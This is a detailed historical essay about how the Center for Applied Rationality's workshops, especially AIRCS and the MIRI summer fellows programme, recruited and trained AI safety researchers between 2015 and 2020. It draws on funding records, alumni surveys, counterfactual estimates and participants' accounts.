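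CFAR has worded its mission in several ways since then. *Center for Applied Rationality*, an undated listing on the charity-rating site Charity Navigator, goes further than Salamon did in 2016. It describes CFAR as doing its own research into how to "align machine intelligence" and how to improve human reasoning. CFAR's *Mission* (2022) instead begins with how human thinking works in practice, to help people solve "the problems that really matter". The page now on CFAR's website, also titled *Mission*, lists AI between bioengineered weapons and climate change among the problems that human intelligence will create over the next century.

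## Workshops designed to recruit AI safety researchers, 2015–2020

CFAR began running programmes for potential AI safety researchers in 2015, more than a year before it announced its new focus. It ran most of them with MIRI or on MIRI's behalf. The main ones were an annual summer fellows programme and, from 2018, a series of short retreats called AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS). Both included CFAR's usual kind of classes, but the organisers looked for participants with mathematical or programming ability and taught them about AI risk, hoping that some would go on to work on it.

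| | Mainline workshop | Summer fellows programme | AIRCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended for | People with any interests | Mainly mathematicians, also programmers and researchers | Mainly computer scientists and programmers |
| Price | $3,900, with some scholarships | Free | Free, including travel from anywhere |
| Length | Four and a half days | Two to three weeks | Four to five days |
| Usual size | About 25 | 14 to 31 | About 15 to 20 |
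| AI content | None officially | MIRI's research agenda and several days of research | Talks and discussions about AI risk |
| Follow-up | Coaching calls and the alumni network | Further work with MIRI's researchers, for some | Alumni workshops, repeat visits, internships or jobs for some |

Since participants paid nothing, these programmes depended on donors. In the comments on CFAR's (2017) review of the year, Salamon wrote that the good CFAR did was almost proportional to the number of free programmes it could run, because those "can target high-impact AI stuff". One reader was surprised that CFAR planned fewer mainline workshops when people would pay about $4,000 for a place. Another replied that an organisation that relied on fees would end up looking for people with money instead of the most promising people to teach.

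The price also changed participants' relationship with their hosts. Mainline participants were customers who could ask for a refund, while those at AIRCS were guests of an organisation that might offer them a job.

### The summer fellows

Salamon announced the first MIRI Summer Fellows Program in late April 2015, ten weeks before it began. Timelines Wiki gives the dates as 7–26 July. CFAR would run it only if it found at least 14 good participants. LessWrong readers complained that most people had already made summer plans. The organisers admitted that the programme was a last-minute idea, but said they could not have planned it a year earlier, before AI risk became a respectable topic. More mathematicians were now interested, and CFAR could run a programme for MIRI with less damage to its broad appeal. CFAR was therefore thinking about how AI work would look to its ordinary customers well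 before readers raised the same concern about the 2016 announcement.

The 2016 programme lasted 16 days and had 14 participants, who ranged from undergraduates and start-up founders to assistant professors. According to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016), it had four parts:

1. a four-day CFAR retreat;
2. a two-day course on MIRI's research agenda;
3. three days of research in groups;
4. three days of other activities, including forecasting practice, individual meetings with MIRI's researchers and planning for future work together.

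MIRI wrote that these programmes had helped it find people to hire, but that their main purpose was to develop participants' problem-solving and mathematical intuition and give them a crash course in its research. MIRI had gained one full-time and two part-time researchers from the 2015 programme.

Three recruits from one summer course is a good result for a small organisation. In 2016, Open Philanthropy lowered its estimate of the value of such recruits, but it still thought the programme had recruited successfully. Its doubts were about the value of the work at MIRI, which could not be judged from the number of hires.

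CFAR ran the programme around September 2017 as the AI Summer Fellows Program, although MIRI did not need it to that year. It did so because it wanted to get better at helping people tackle AI risk and found that working with mathematicians and programmers gave it new ideas. About 50 people applied for 20 places. The next year CFAR received over 170 applications for 30 places, so the acceptance rate fell from about 40% to 18%.

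The 2018 programme ran for 18 days. CFAR and MIRI wrote in *AI Summer Fellows Program applications open* that it was meant to help people make progress on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what their users want even when the systems are far more capable than the users. MIRI (2018) reported that the programme was more mathematical and started more lasting collaborations than in earlier years, and that it ended with a burst of new write-ups by participants. All six of MIRI's summer interns attended, so the programme also trained people MIRI had already chosen.

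The programme went back to its old name, the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, in 2019. In *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open* (2019), the organisers asked for people with "a serious interest in making technical progress" on alignment. According to CFAR's *August Newsletter* (2019), 31 people took part over 14 days. They tried doing research, practised double crux, published some of their ideas on LessWrong, and heard from Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch about their research.

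### Machine learning researchers and AI strategy

In September 2016 CFAR held a workshop for machine learning researchers, a group that Open Philanthropy wanted more of in AI safety. A CFAR staff member later described it as a one-off experiment that combined most of a standard workshop with an extra day of discussion about AI alignment. The Future of Life Institute paid for it, probably through its 2015 grant for "45 of the most promising AI students". Timelines Wiki does not settle which event that grant was for. The staff member put attendance at about 23, roughly half the number in the grant.

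CFAR wrote that the workshop was mainly meant to make researchers think more carefully about the effects of AI. The workshop was therefore closer than the other programmes to the aim Salamon set out that December, of improving people's judgement rather than winning them over. CFAR admitted that it had found it hard to tell whether the workshop had worked. One participant wrote years later that they had left it confused.

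CFAR also ran a Workshop on AI Safety Strategy but published very little about it. In November 2017, CFAR spent several days with a few MIRI researchers to exchange ideas, not to recruit anyone. Sabien noticed that several CFAR techniques dealt with a problem similar to one MIRI was studying, which was how far to let a very intelligent AI act on its own judgement when its creators disagreed with it. People face a similar question when they wonder whether to keep a promise they once made to themselves.

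In 2017 CFAR tried to compare its AI programmes with its mainline workshops. Staff rated how much more good they expected each alumnus to do because of CFAR, on a scale from 0.1 to 10. When every programme a person had attended got full credit for their rating, the average for an AI programme was 3.7 times the average for a mainline workshop. When only the first programme got credit, the ratio was 2.9. CFAR used the average of the two ratios, 3.3.

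That figure reflects both the effect of the programmes and the choice of participants. For the AI programmes, CFAR had picked people who already looked likely to do AI safety work, and its own staff then decided how much such work was worth. CFAR's interviews with some of its most successful alumni are slightly better evidence. Nine of these alumni did technical AI safety work. For four of them, an AI programme had been the most influential part of their contact with CFAR, although only about one in nine of its programmes focused on AI safety. All nine had heard of AI risk before they first came to CFAR.

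### AIRCS, from application to decision

MIRI was in the middle of a hiring drive when AIRCS began in February 2018. It wanted about ten new research staff by the end of 2019, and its new projects needed software engineers as well as mathematicians. In its 2018 update, MIRI described the workshops as invite-only and "targeted at potential future hires". Salamon had argued little more than a year earlier that AI safety lacked good judgement more than it lacked people. AIRCS still taught reasoning, but MIRI, CFAR's partner, also needed more staff.

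The two organisations ran eight workshops in 2018, according to MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019), and MIRI (2019) counted another eight in 2019. Each workshop had 15 to 20 participants, which gives a total of 240 to 320 places, some of which went to people who had attended before.

Arthur Milchior, a logician who took part in 2019, gives the most detailed account of the process in *AIRCS Workshop*. He is critical in places, but MIRI linked to his post in its *February 2020 Newsletter*, so it evidently did not think him unfair. He had been a postdoctoral researcher and needed a salary. In February 2019 he saw a post by Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI researcher and recruiter, encouraging software engineers in effective altruism to apply. Milchior was not quite a software engineer or an effective altruist, but he applied anyway and was considered for an internship.

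Milchior began with an easy online programming quiz, then had two one-hour calls with a MIRI researcher. In the first, he said he was not convinced that MIRI's work was important, and assumed that this would end his application, but it didn't. The second was a technical interview on programming and theory, with a short exercise. The interviewer then invited him to AIRCS and gave him a two-day programming task. MIRI paid him more for two hours of this task than a French doctoral student earned in a day.

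A former staff member recalled that all or most participants had a technical interview before being invited. Not all of them wanted a job at MIRI. Some of the people Milchior met had come out of curiosity, and one already knew the research literature well enough to cite it from memory. A friend of his with a doctorate in economics had also received an invitation. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* explains that the organisers recruited largely from communities whose ways of thinking seemed to suit the problem, such as functional programming, a style with close ties to mathematics.

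The workshop lasted four days and five nights at CFAR's house in Bodega Bay. Staff repeated each 70-minute session several times for different small groups. Participants learned double crux, the inner simulator and other CFAR techniques, and practised them on a problem about AI or on one of their own. Shlegeris gave a talk comparing the computing power of the world's brains with that of its computers, which seemed to imply that a supercomputer should already be able to simulate a person. He asked the group what was wrong with the argument. Salamon asked another group to list reasons why thinking about AI risk might be a bad idea. They suggested that it could bring dangerous AI closer, and that some people would panic and be unable to act.

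The former staff member estimated that about a quarter of the content was Circling, a guided conversation in which people try to say what they are feeling and thinking as they talk. Milchior joined two small circles in the first two days and a long one with everybody on the third. He was never sure what they were for. Another participant asked why they were doing this when they had only four days and had come to talk about AI.

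Milchior accepted that even a 2% chance of losing all life within a century would justify a hundred research careers, but he had hoped to learn why the staff thought the chance was that high. One person he asked told him that fewer than ten breakthroughs separated machine learning from human-level AI. After a longer conversation, just after the class on double crux, he concluded that he was much more pessimistic than the staff about the future of scientific research. The conversation did not recruit him, but it went well by the standard Salamon had set in 2016, because it revealed what the disagreement depended on.

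Half a week after the workshop, Shlegeris wrote to Milchior that MIRI did not want to go ahead with him "right now". Milchior suspected that his doubts had counted against him, because a MIRI staff member had told him that his questions showed he did not really understand the risks. Shlegeris gave a different reason in the comments on *AIRCS Workshop*. He thought Milchior was very smart and a good programmer, but had guessed before the workshop that Milchior knew too little about AI safety to join MIRI immediately. Inviting Milchior had been a gamble, and the workshop convinced Shlegeris that his guess was right.

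### How many people AIRCS recruited

MIRI reported that, of the people who attended in 2018, one had joined it full-time, four had taken internships, and about ten had good prospects of joining within a year. Several others had gone to other AI safety organisations. The full-time recruit was presumably Ben Weinstein-Raun, a software engineer from the self-driving car company Cruise, whom MIRI hired that year after he attended a workshop.

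By August 2019, CFAR knew of eight AIRCS alumni who had found new full-time jobs in AI safety, and roughly half of them said the workshops had played a substantial part. If about 200 people had attended by then, about one in 25 had moved into the field, and about one in 50 gave AIRCS much of the credit. Eighteen months is a short time to change careers, and Salamon pointed out that some people came several times over months or years while they learned about the subject. The organisers held an alumni workshop that summer for people who wanted to go further.

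At the end of 2019, MIRI had eight new research staff and expected a ninth in February, which was close to its target. MIRI wrote that its hires and job trials were "typically drawn" from AIRCS. But a workshop had become a normal stage in MIRI's hiring, so this does not mean that AIRCS caused most of those hires. Milchior, for example, had applied for a position before MIRI invited him to a workshop. If he had been hired, he too would have counted as drawn from AIRCS.

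The workshops were also expensive. MIRI spent about $3.75 million in 2018, almost $1 million more than it had first planned, and recruitment, including AIRCS, was the largest use of the extra money. Open Philanthropy had doubted the value of MIRI's recruits in 2016, but in 2019 it recommended $2,652,500 for MIRI over two years and listed the computer scientist workshops and the summer fellows programme among MIRI's planned activities. A writer who reviewed AI safety charities on the EA Forum thought AIRCS very valuable for bringing in technically talented people, whose shortage the writer considered one of the field's main bottlenecks.

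### Helping participants while judging them

The former staff member who described the interviews also described the awkwardness of AIRCS. Staff and participants were assessing each other, and the workshop was to some extent introducing people to the culture of MIRI and the rationalist community. Yet the staff also wanted to help each person on that person's own terms, including with philosophical confusions and inner conflicts. It could feel callous when someone on the staff spent days in deep personal conversation with a participant, then went to a meeting and decided fairly quickly not to select that person.

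Milchior experienced the same thing as a candidate. CFAR's classes required a personal problem to work on, and his biggest one was that he had no salary. The person teaching him to solve it might later be asked whether MIRI should hire him. In the Circling sessions, he felt he was supposed to be as honest as possible about his feelings in front of people who were considering him for an internship. Shlegeris called this a pretty bad description of Circling, but was sorry it had come across that way. At the end, Milchior had to fill in a feedback form on the workshop, which was partly his job interview, before he knew the result.

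During a trip to the beach, Milchior told Shlegeris how difficult this was and suggested warning candidates. He added that he would find the workshop easier if he already knew the answer, but immediately said that he wasn't asking for one. He later admitted that this was untrue, but he had thought that asking would hurt his chances. Shlegeris replied online that he believed he did warn candidates, that he tried to be as open with them as he could, and that this often wasn't enough. Salamon thanked Milchior for describing what he had found distressing. She wrote that the organisers kept making small adjustments in response to such comments, and that AIRCS was only partly a recruiting programme for MIRI. She was also content for people to discover there that AI safety did not suit them.

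The former staff member thought the team had handled the tension well overall, partly because the recruiting was no secret and the staff knew about the conflict and discussed it at the time. The staff member also said that most participants had a good experience, whether or not MIRI hired them, and that the rest mainly felt they had wasted their time. The staff member knew of no case of a participant being exploited or mistreated, but asked to hear of any. Sabien has since taken a much harsher view of how some CFAR staff treated participants in general.

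The claim about openness is mostly right. MIRI wrote publicly in 2018 that it was looking for future employees, and Milchior knew why he was there. But in a version of its AIRCS page updated in 2023, MIRI calls the workshops a gathering place for discussion and does not mention jobs, so someone who read only that page could have missed their recruiting purpose. The claim that participants came to no harm is harder to check, because a rejected candidate who still hoped to work in such a small field would have been very unlikely to tell the staff about any harm. Milchior did speak up, and his account largely supports the staff member's. He found parts of the workshop awkward and hard to enjoy, but he wrote that the staff really cared about participants and that he was glad to have gone.

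His account also shows that openness did not remove the conflict. In 2016 Salamon had promised that CFAR would use no method that worked less well once people understood it. Milchior knew that MIRI was assessing him, and this made him more guarded. He held back part of his objection to Shlegeris's talk, partly because he thought that voicing it would not help his application. The assessment therefore made the conversations less honest and presumably gave MIRI a less accurate picture of him.

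Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer whom MIRI had hired in 2018, had a better time than Milchior. By early 2020 he had attended eight to ten of the workshops, partly to learn how to talk about AI safety with the "hardcore computer scientists and mathematicians" he knew, and he wrote that he had very much enjoyed working with MIRI. Because he already had his job, he could take part without worrying about whether he would be hired. Another commenter thought that Milchior had found the situation harder than most people did, but that the problem was common at rationalist and effective altruist events, where socializing can affect someone's chances of getting a job.

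MIRI had planned ten AIRCS workshops for 2020, but the pandemic ended the series early that year. *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here's what happened next* describes how the pandemic affected one applicant. The applicant wanted to become a researcher and applied in late February for a software engineering job, which seemed the easiest way in for a foreigner. On 2 March they took the same kind of quiz as Milchior. MIRI then stopped hiring and promised to get in touch when the pandemic allowed it to start again, but the applicant was still waiting to hear more than two years later.

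## How much of CFAR's work fed AI safety: money, staff time and careers

AIRCS and the summer fellows programme were meant to bring people into AI safety, but CFAR also ran dozens of ordinary workshops. Whether CFAR as a whole was mainly a route into AI safety depends on whether one looks at who funded it, how its staff spent their time, or what its alumni did afterwards.

### Who paid, and why

Salamon writes in *What's going on at CFAR?* that a large majority of CFAR's donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people worried about AI risk. She says they gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI and, to a lesser extent, other AI safety groups, or because they thought it would help with AI risk in some other way. She gives no figures, but she was close to the organisation's finances throughout and had little reason to exaggerate, since she was then raising money for a CFAR that had stopped recruiting.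 One donor wrote on the EA Forum that nearly everything CFAR did was for the sake of people likely to influence AI, so the donor didn't distinguish much between its workshops.

By June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality*, Open Philanthropy had given CFAR more than $3.5 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund more than $1.6 million, and Effective Altruism Funds more than $300,000. The total is about what CFAR would have earned from 55 workshops with 25 guests each paying $3,900. CFAR ran about sixty retreats before the pandemic, and many guests paid less or nothing, so these three funders probably gave it more than its guests did. Some of the funders' money, however, arrived after the workshops had stopped.

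Part of the smallest total came from the Long-Term Future Fund, whose managers pool and distribute other people's donations. The fund's *April 2019* (2019) lists $150,000 for CFAR out of $875,150 for 21 recipients. Every other recipient got less than half as much as CFAR, including MIRI, which got $50,000. CFAR could spend its grant as it liked, while many of the other grants paid for specific AI safety research.

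Donors who care about AI may also fund other work. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality General Support* describes its 2016 grant to CFAR as one of a few meant to expand and support effective altruism, and some of the money went to a camp for school students. Still, the funders' interests affected what CFAR measured. CFAR's *Metrics and Milestones*, part of its proposal for that grant, offered to track how satisfied participants were, how effective they became, and what alumni and donors thought of CFAR. It also offered to track significant changes in participants' plans, as a measure of their attempts to be effective altruists. Open Philanthropy most wanted the figure for these plan changes to be published.

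By the end of 2019, CFAR's funding looked less secure. In its review of the previous two years, CFAR (2019) reported that it had about twelve months of reserves but that its long-term institutional funding was uncertain. It did not say which funder might leave, or why. Telleen-Lawton (2019), in *CFAR's 2019 Fundraiser*, told LessWrong readers that this made donations unusually valuable. CFAR also told potential donors that its work had disproportionately benefited MIRI's research, and that anyone who thought little of that research should rate CFAR's impact correspondingly lower.

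MIRI paid the direct expenses of AIRCS and lent researchers to help run it, because it wanted to hire for particular research programmes. It later discontinued those programmes. Salamon wrote in October 2021 that this, more than the pandemic, was why AIRCS had not resumed once vaccines were available.

### Staff time and the 60% figure

According to a former staff member, CFAR spent most of its effort between 2015 and 2018 on things other than supplying MIRI with people. It ran a few programmes for that purpose and watched for promising people at its ordinary workshops. AIRCS began as a fairly independent project that occasionally used CFAR's logistical support. CFAR gradually put more work into it, until it was one of the organisation's two or three most important activities.

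By its own figures, CFAR devoted roughly a third of its staff time to AIRCS in 2018 and 2019. Counting the summer fellows programme as well, about half of its workshop output in those years was for recruiting and training technical AI safety researchers. CFAR had kept its total number of workshop days roughly constant for three years, so AIRCS replaced other workshops rather than adding to them. The staff-time figure is approximate because CFAR assumed that the time staff spent between workshops, preparing classes or handling admissions, was divided in the same way as the workshops themselves.

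People sometimes put the share at 60%, a number from the same October 2021 discussion on LessWrong. Salamon had written that CFAR would probably not be "the same sort of MIRI funnel going forward". A commenter took her to mean that between 2018 and 2020 CFAR had been "about 60% a hiring ground and only 40% something else". Her comment contained no percentage, so the 60% is one reader's paraphrase. CFAR's estimate of about half is the better figure to use because it was made at the time by people who could check the calendar.

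Not all of that half was recruitment. About half of the AIRCS curriculum was CFAR's usual rationality material. One staff member objected to calling the series outreach or a way to cause career changes, and thought its main purpose was to help participants adjust to a disorienting subject. Similarly, CFAR wrote that its work in general aimed to spread "a particular set of epistemic norms among a particular set of people". It said its name misled people into thinking it wanted to make the whole population more rational, and that it was considering a new one. That aim goes beyond recruitment, but the particular people were mostly those who might work on existential risk.

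### What CFAR found when it surveyed its alumni

Salamon reached her figure of about 1,900 people at programmes of four and a half days or longer by adding up the guests at each programme. Someone who went to one mainline workshop and two long AIRCS retreats would count three times, so the number of individuals is lower. CFAR had 894 alumni in June 2017, and it tried to find out how many of them were doing more good because of CFAR.

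CFAR sent all its alumni a survey in May 2016 and a revised version in June 2017. It asked whether they thought contact with CFAR had increased their positive impact on the world and, if so, what they were doing differently. Staff then read each person's answers and judged whether the person's current path was high-impact, whether it was substantially better than their old one, and whether CFAR had played a significant part in the change. CFAR counted anyone who met all three criteria as having an "increase in expected impact".

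Future impact counted if the person was taking concrete steps towards it. Donors had to give at least $5,000 to effective charities or plan to give 5% of their income, and the money had to be more than they would have given without CFAR. Staff counted 159 people, including a few they added after talking to them.

| Main kind of work | Alumni |
|---|---|
| Donating to effective altruist organisations or causes | 32 |
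| Preparing for a career in technical AI safety | 28 |
| Other effective altruist work, or preparing for it | 27 |
| Working with other effective altruist or AI organisations, such as 80,000 Hours or DeepMind | 19 |
| Leading or helping to run local groups or events | 17 |
| Working or collaborating with MIRI | 15 |
| Working with CFAR or its summer camps for students | 13 |
| Other | 8 |
| Total | 159 |

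Only two of these groups, with 43 people in total, were definitely about AI safety. That is about a quarter of those whose impact had increased, and just under 5% of all alumni. The 28 who were preparing for a career did not yet have a job in the field or a record of relevant work. Not all of the 19 people at the other organisations worked on AI, but even counting all of them would raise the share of alumni to only 7%. Donors were the largest group.

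The totals are uncertain because roughly half the alumni did not fill in the survey. If none of them had increased their impact because of CFAR, 18% of all alumni had. If they resembled the respondents, the figure would be about 36%. That is probably too high, since people whose lives CFAR had changed would be keener to say so. On the other hand, CFAR counted about a quarter of respondents as having no increase only because they had written too little to judge.

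It also matters that CFAR's own staff decided what counted as a better path and how much of it was due to CFAR, when its largest funder wanted to see this kind of change. The staff also thought highly of AI safety. A doctor who became a better doctor after a workshop might not have met their first criterion.

CFAR compared the 159 with the other people who took the survey. Of the 159, 35% had volunteered for CFAR or attended an alumni workshop since April 2015, and 29% reported moving to the San Francisco Bay Area because of CFAR. Each figure was 7% among the others. Alumni whom CFAR knew to have been involved in effective altruism or the rationalist community before their first workshop were also more likely to have increased their impact: 32% did, compared with 14% of other alumni.

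These differences fit the stories of people like Zolayvar, who kept returning as a volunteer before she changed course. But CFAR warned that the differences might not be causal. People who were already excited about rationality and effective altruism would be more likely to come back, move to Berkeley and end up in such jobs, whatever happened at a workshop.

CFAR compared its programmes using ratings that only went up to 10, and it learned only a little from them. It thought one person's impact could be more than a hundred times another's, for example if one founded and ran a charity and the other gave that charity $5,000. The total for all alumni would depend on whether a founder scored 10, 80 or 200, and nobody could say which was right. People at MIRI and the other organisations had the highest average ratings, and donors had some of the lowest.

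In July 2017 CFAR asked 29 of its highest-impact alumni for twenty-minute interviews, leaving out those whose impact came mainly from working at CFAR. Two did not reply or did not want a profile. CFAR concluded that it hadn't much affected the paths of five of the other 27, even though it had picked people partly because its influence on them seemed plausible.

Of the 22 who remained, 12 worked on AI safety and 10 on building up effective altruism, for example at 80,000 Hours. CFAR's staff thought 13 of the 22 had gained at least as much expected impact as an effective altruist organisation gets from a new employee. But the staff had included more than half of the 22 mainly for what they expected these people to do in future, which is easy to overestimate.

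The interviews were more careful than the survey. Most of each conversation was about what "counterfactual you" would be doing in a world without CFAR. Polite people tend to say yes when asked whether CFAR helped them, but they also tend to say that their counterfactual self would be doing valuable things, so with this question politeness no longer favours CFAR. The interviewers also asked about other influences and for specifics, such as which conversation had mattered. CFAR kept the profiles private because they contained personal details, so outsiders cannot check its ratings. CFAR also pointed out that its method would probably miss people it had drawn away from more valuable work.

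### Who would have moved anyway

The counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the workshop, is the hardest part to estimate. An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on it. Suppose 400 people attend workshops that cost donors $1.6 million. Two years later, 40 of them work on AI safety, and all 40 say the workshop influenced them.

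| Invented example | Few would have moved anyway | Most would have moved anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Guests who moved into AI safety | 40 | 40 |
| Would have moved without the workshop | 8 | 32 |
| Extra people in the field | 32 | 8 |
| Cost to donors per extra person | $50,000 | $200,000 |

A survey of alumni would find 40 career changes in both cases, but the workshops caused four times as many of them in the first case as in the second. Getting people into the field sooner also has some value. If a career lasts twenty years and the workshops save a year for everyone who would have moved anyway, the field gains 648 years of work in the first case and 192 in the second, which is still more than a threefold difference.

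There are good reasons to think that the second case partly applies to AI researchers. Of the 12 people CFAR profiled for their work on AI safety, eight had already made the subject a major focus before they came, and the other four at least knew about it. Some had already done research with MIRI. CFAR recognised most of the 22 as especially promising when they arrived, which suggests that it was good at spotting talent but also that many would have done well without it.

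In case studies that CFAR published in January 2017, several MIRI researchers guessed what they would have done without CFAR. Patrick LaVictoire, who attended a 2012 workshop while torn between academia and a job as a data scientist, thought that CFAR's existence had raised his chance of working at MIRI from about 30% to about 60%. Half of the 60% is due to CFAR, so given that he did join, the chance that CFAR made the difference is about one half, assuming that it deterred nobody who would otherwise have joined.

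Jessica Taylor was planning to do machine learning research at Google when she attended a workshop in January 2015 and spent much of it thinking about her career. She put the chance that she would never have joined MIRI without CFAR at between 10% and 50%. By Taylor's and LaVictoire's own estimates, CFAR added between 0.6 and 1 researchers in total, though a simple count would give two. LaVictoire warned that his guess was probably not very accurate.

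Others said they would otherwise have faced a delay or an obstacle. Scott Garrabrant had already made progress on some of MIRI's problems when he attended the first summer fellows programme in 2015. Afterwards he finished his doctorate in five months and joined MIRI that December. He thought that without the programme he would most likely have joined half a year later, though he might have taken an academic post instead.

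Benya Fallenstein had also worked with MIRI before her workshop, and MIRI had discussed hiring her, but she could not bear the idea of leaving her doctoral programme and could not say why. After a workshop in July 2013, she used goal factoring and other techniques in a conversation with a CFAR staff member to work out what was bothering her. She found that the problems could be fixed, and took the job. This is the clearest case of a class leading to a career in AI safety, although she was already close to such a career before the workshop.

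Whether an extra applicant adds anything also depends on the employer. If MIRI could have hired someone equally good, LaVictoire's arrival would have changed who did the work but not how much got done. But Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, thought that MIRI was so short of suitable people between 2013 and 2016 that losing a researcher would usually have meant a smaller team. He also estimated that 5–10% of MIRI's research output was due to CFAR making its staff more effective, which a count of career changes would leave out.

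Credit is hard to divide because most people had several influences. In 2015 and 2016, 80,000 Hours found 46 people with relevant quantitative training who said its advice had led them to switch towards AI safety research. CFAR's 43 alumni date from roughly the same period. Nobody has published the overlap between the two lists, so adding them might count many people twice. A student could read Yudkowsky, take advice from 80,000 Hours, attend a CFAR workshop and join MIRI. Yudkowsky, 80,000 Hours and CFAR could each fairly say that the student might not have got there without them.

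A randomised trial could have helped estimate the 2018 summer programme's effect on careers. CFAR turned away most applicants, and could have chosen at random among those near the borderline, then checked a few years later who worked on AI safety. The result might still have been inconclusive. If six of thirty admitted applicants went into the field and three of thirty rejected ones did, chance could easily explain the difference. CFAR acknowledged in 2019 that neither its staff nor its participants were very good at predicting what would have happened otherwise.

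### Open Philanthropy's survey of 2020

The best check from outside CFAR is a survey that Open Philanthropy ran between September and November 2020. It covered people in "longtermist" work, which aims to make the far future go well, for example by reducing the risks from AI or engineered plagues or by building effective altruism. Open Philanthropy asked advisers in these fields to name people with especially valuable careers, focusing on those who had become prominent since mid-2017. It invited 242 people, and 217 responded. Each respondent received $200 and probably needed about three hours.

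Open Philanthropy's survey avoids one weakness of CFAR's because it started from people in the field, who had no special connection with CFAR and could leave it out of their answers. Open Philanthropy first asked them to think of anything since their early teens that had increased their expected positive impact, and to choose the four most important things. It only later showed them a list of 34 organisations, writings and meeting places to rate.

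Fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents named CFAR among their top four. Open Philanthropy said this still put CFAR fourth by number of mentions because the answers were so varied, with many people listing things like a supportive family or an open mind. Across the various measures, CFAR, OpenAI and LessWrong were in a second tier. They did as well as the leaders on some measures and much worse on others. The first tier included 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, and the writings of Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the philosopher Peter Singer.

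This is fairly strong evidence that CFAR mattered to the people in this field and was one route among many. The main workshops also fed the field, since Open Philanthropy credited CFAR's standing to them as well as to AIRCS and the summer programme. CFAR's score depends partly on how Open Philanthropy split the credit for joint programmes. When someone named one, it gave half to CFAR and half to MIRI, a ratio Salamon had recommended.

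The answers depended a good deal on how Open Philanthropy asked. Open Philanthropy itself came first or second when respondents chose influences from the list, but thirteenth or fifteenth when they named influences unprompted. In a sample of fifty, about a fifth named one organisation or piece of writing as a top factor and later ranked a different one above it.

Some of the advisers who chose respondents worked for organisations on the list, and CFAR was among the groups that commented on the survey's design. The survey also covered only successes, so, as Rose notes in *Introduction & Takeaways*, it provides little information about people who started towards such work and turned away. Most of the influences it recorded dated from 2015 to 2018, so it would have captured little of AIRCS's effect. Rose also found that groups and writings associated with rationalism tended to receive more negative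 responses than the rest, with some exceptions, even where their overall effect looked good. Open Philanthropy did not publish a separate figure for CFAR.

The yearly reviews that some donors used to compare AI safety charities are much less useful here, because their author judged organisations mainly by the research they produced, and CFAR's output was people. The *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity*, which covers research from 2017, gives separate sections to MIRI and five other organisations but not to CFAR. The 2019 review praised AIRCS but still gave CFAR no entry of its own, and a reader asked why.

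### A small share of alumni and a large share of the field

In December 2019 CFAR counted 66 technical researchers working on AI alignment at MIRI, at university centres in Berkeley and Oxford, and on the alignment teams of DeepMind and OpenAI. Of these, 38 had attended a workshop of some sort, and workshops seemed to have had "some non-trivial causal role" in the careers of at least 15 of them.

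The larger number is weaker evidence of CFAR's influence, because a researcher may attend a workshop after getting the job. In 2013, for example, Muehlhauser planned for nearly all of MIRI's staff to attend one. The 15 careers in which CFAR claimed a "non-trivial" role are more informative, though that could mean anything from a decisive conversation to a nudge. CFAR did not claim to have influenced the other 23.

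Those 15 people were less than 2% of the alumni CFAR already had in 2017, but nearly a quarter of the researchers it counted. Even if half of them would have become alignment researchers anyway, CFAR would have added seven or eight people to that group, more than a tenth of its size. In a field this small, an organisation could matter a great deal even if it changed the careers of very few of its participants. In its 2019 review, CFAR guessed that career changes made up only about half of its impact. It attributed the rest to technical education, useful friendships and better reasoning about existential risk, but said its evidence for these was less clear.

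Staff time is the best guide to CFAR's purpose because its staff controlled it directly. It suggests that the workshops were a pipeline into AI safety from 2018, when half of their output went to AI safety, but not for most of the years before. The donations suggest a pipeline throughout, though they reflect donors' hopes more than what guests received. Alumni careers don't suggest a pipeline when judged by what usually happened to attendees, but they do when judged by where the AI safety field found its researchers, which is what most of CFAR's donors cared about.

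## How staff, participants and critics later judged the recruitment

CFAR stopped running workshops in early 2020 because the pandemic ruled out having two dozen strangers share a house for several days. It had already planned to spend a couple of months that year reading and thinking, and staff now called the whole break a sabbatical. They considered online workshops, mentoring by video and helping other organisations. CFAR ran some small experiments and four free workshops in the Czech Republic in autumn 2022, but otherwise did not return to its old format until 2025.

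The five-year gap had causes besides the pandemic. MIRI had dropped the research programmes that AIRCS was finding staff for, and Salamon changed her mind in 2020 about how an organisation like CFAR should work. She found the change hard to put into words, but by 2025 she could approximate it with the rule that nobody should make large sacrifices for an organisation unless the person responsible understands from experience why this should help, and can see whether it does. In *What's going on at CFAR?* she writes that before 2020 many staff worked more than 60 hours a week and made other sacrifices for CFAR. She no longer wants anyone to do that based on a vague promise that it will help with AI risk, because nobody can check the promise. She fears that hard work on those terms can easily do more harm than good.

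Between 2020 and 2025 Salamon published several essays about what had gone wrong. They are the fullest inside account of the recruiting and are unflattering to her, but she wrote them in hindsight and labelled one "personal guesswork".

### How recruiting affected what CFAR taught

Salamon published the first of these essays, *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles* (2020), shortly before the workshops stopped. In one example, she describes realising, after some months as a mathematics tutor, that she had unconsciously learned to get students to act as if her explanations made sense. She found it rewarding when they seemed to follow, so she got better at creating that appearance and worse at noticing when they were lost. She calls this a reality-masking puzzle, meaning a problem that people can "solve" by hiding information from themselves. Whittling a stick is mostly a reality-revealing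 puzzle, because you can see at once where the knife slipped.

CFAR found it hard to persuade people to think about AI risk. In Salamon's experience, many people who hear about the subject, even good scientists, give a stock reply, such as that AIs would never hurt us because they are our offspring, and then change the subject. CFAR therefore let participants practise the necessary kinds of thinking on ordinary problems first. Someone who had learned to consult the inner simulator about a plan for next week could later consult it about AI. The classes suited participants with any aims, but Salamon also saw them as preparation for the argument about AI risk.

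The practice also weakened habits that protect people from bad ideas. Salamon calls these habits the "epistemic immune system", and her examples include a gut feeling that some groups or ideas are distasteful, a wish to pursue many goals instead of one, and a readiness to do things simply because they belong to one's role. CFAR's goal factoring class used to teach people to name the result they wanted from studying, instead of saying that they studied because they were students. This can free someone from a pointless degree, but it can also leave them without an answer when somebody argues that preventing extinction outweighs everything else they care about. Salamon worried that people who suppressed some of these habits to think about AI would later be worse at detecting other false claims. She guessed that the damage was significant but not overwhelming.

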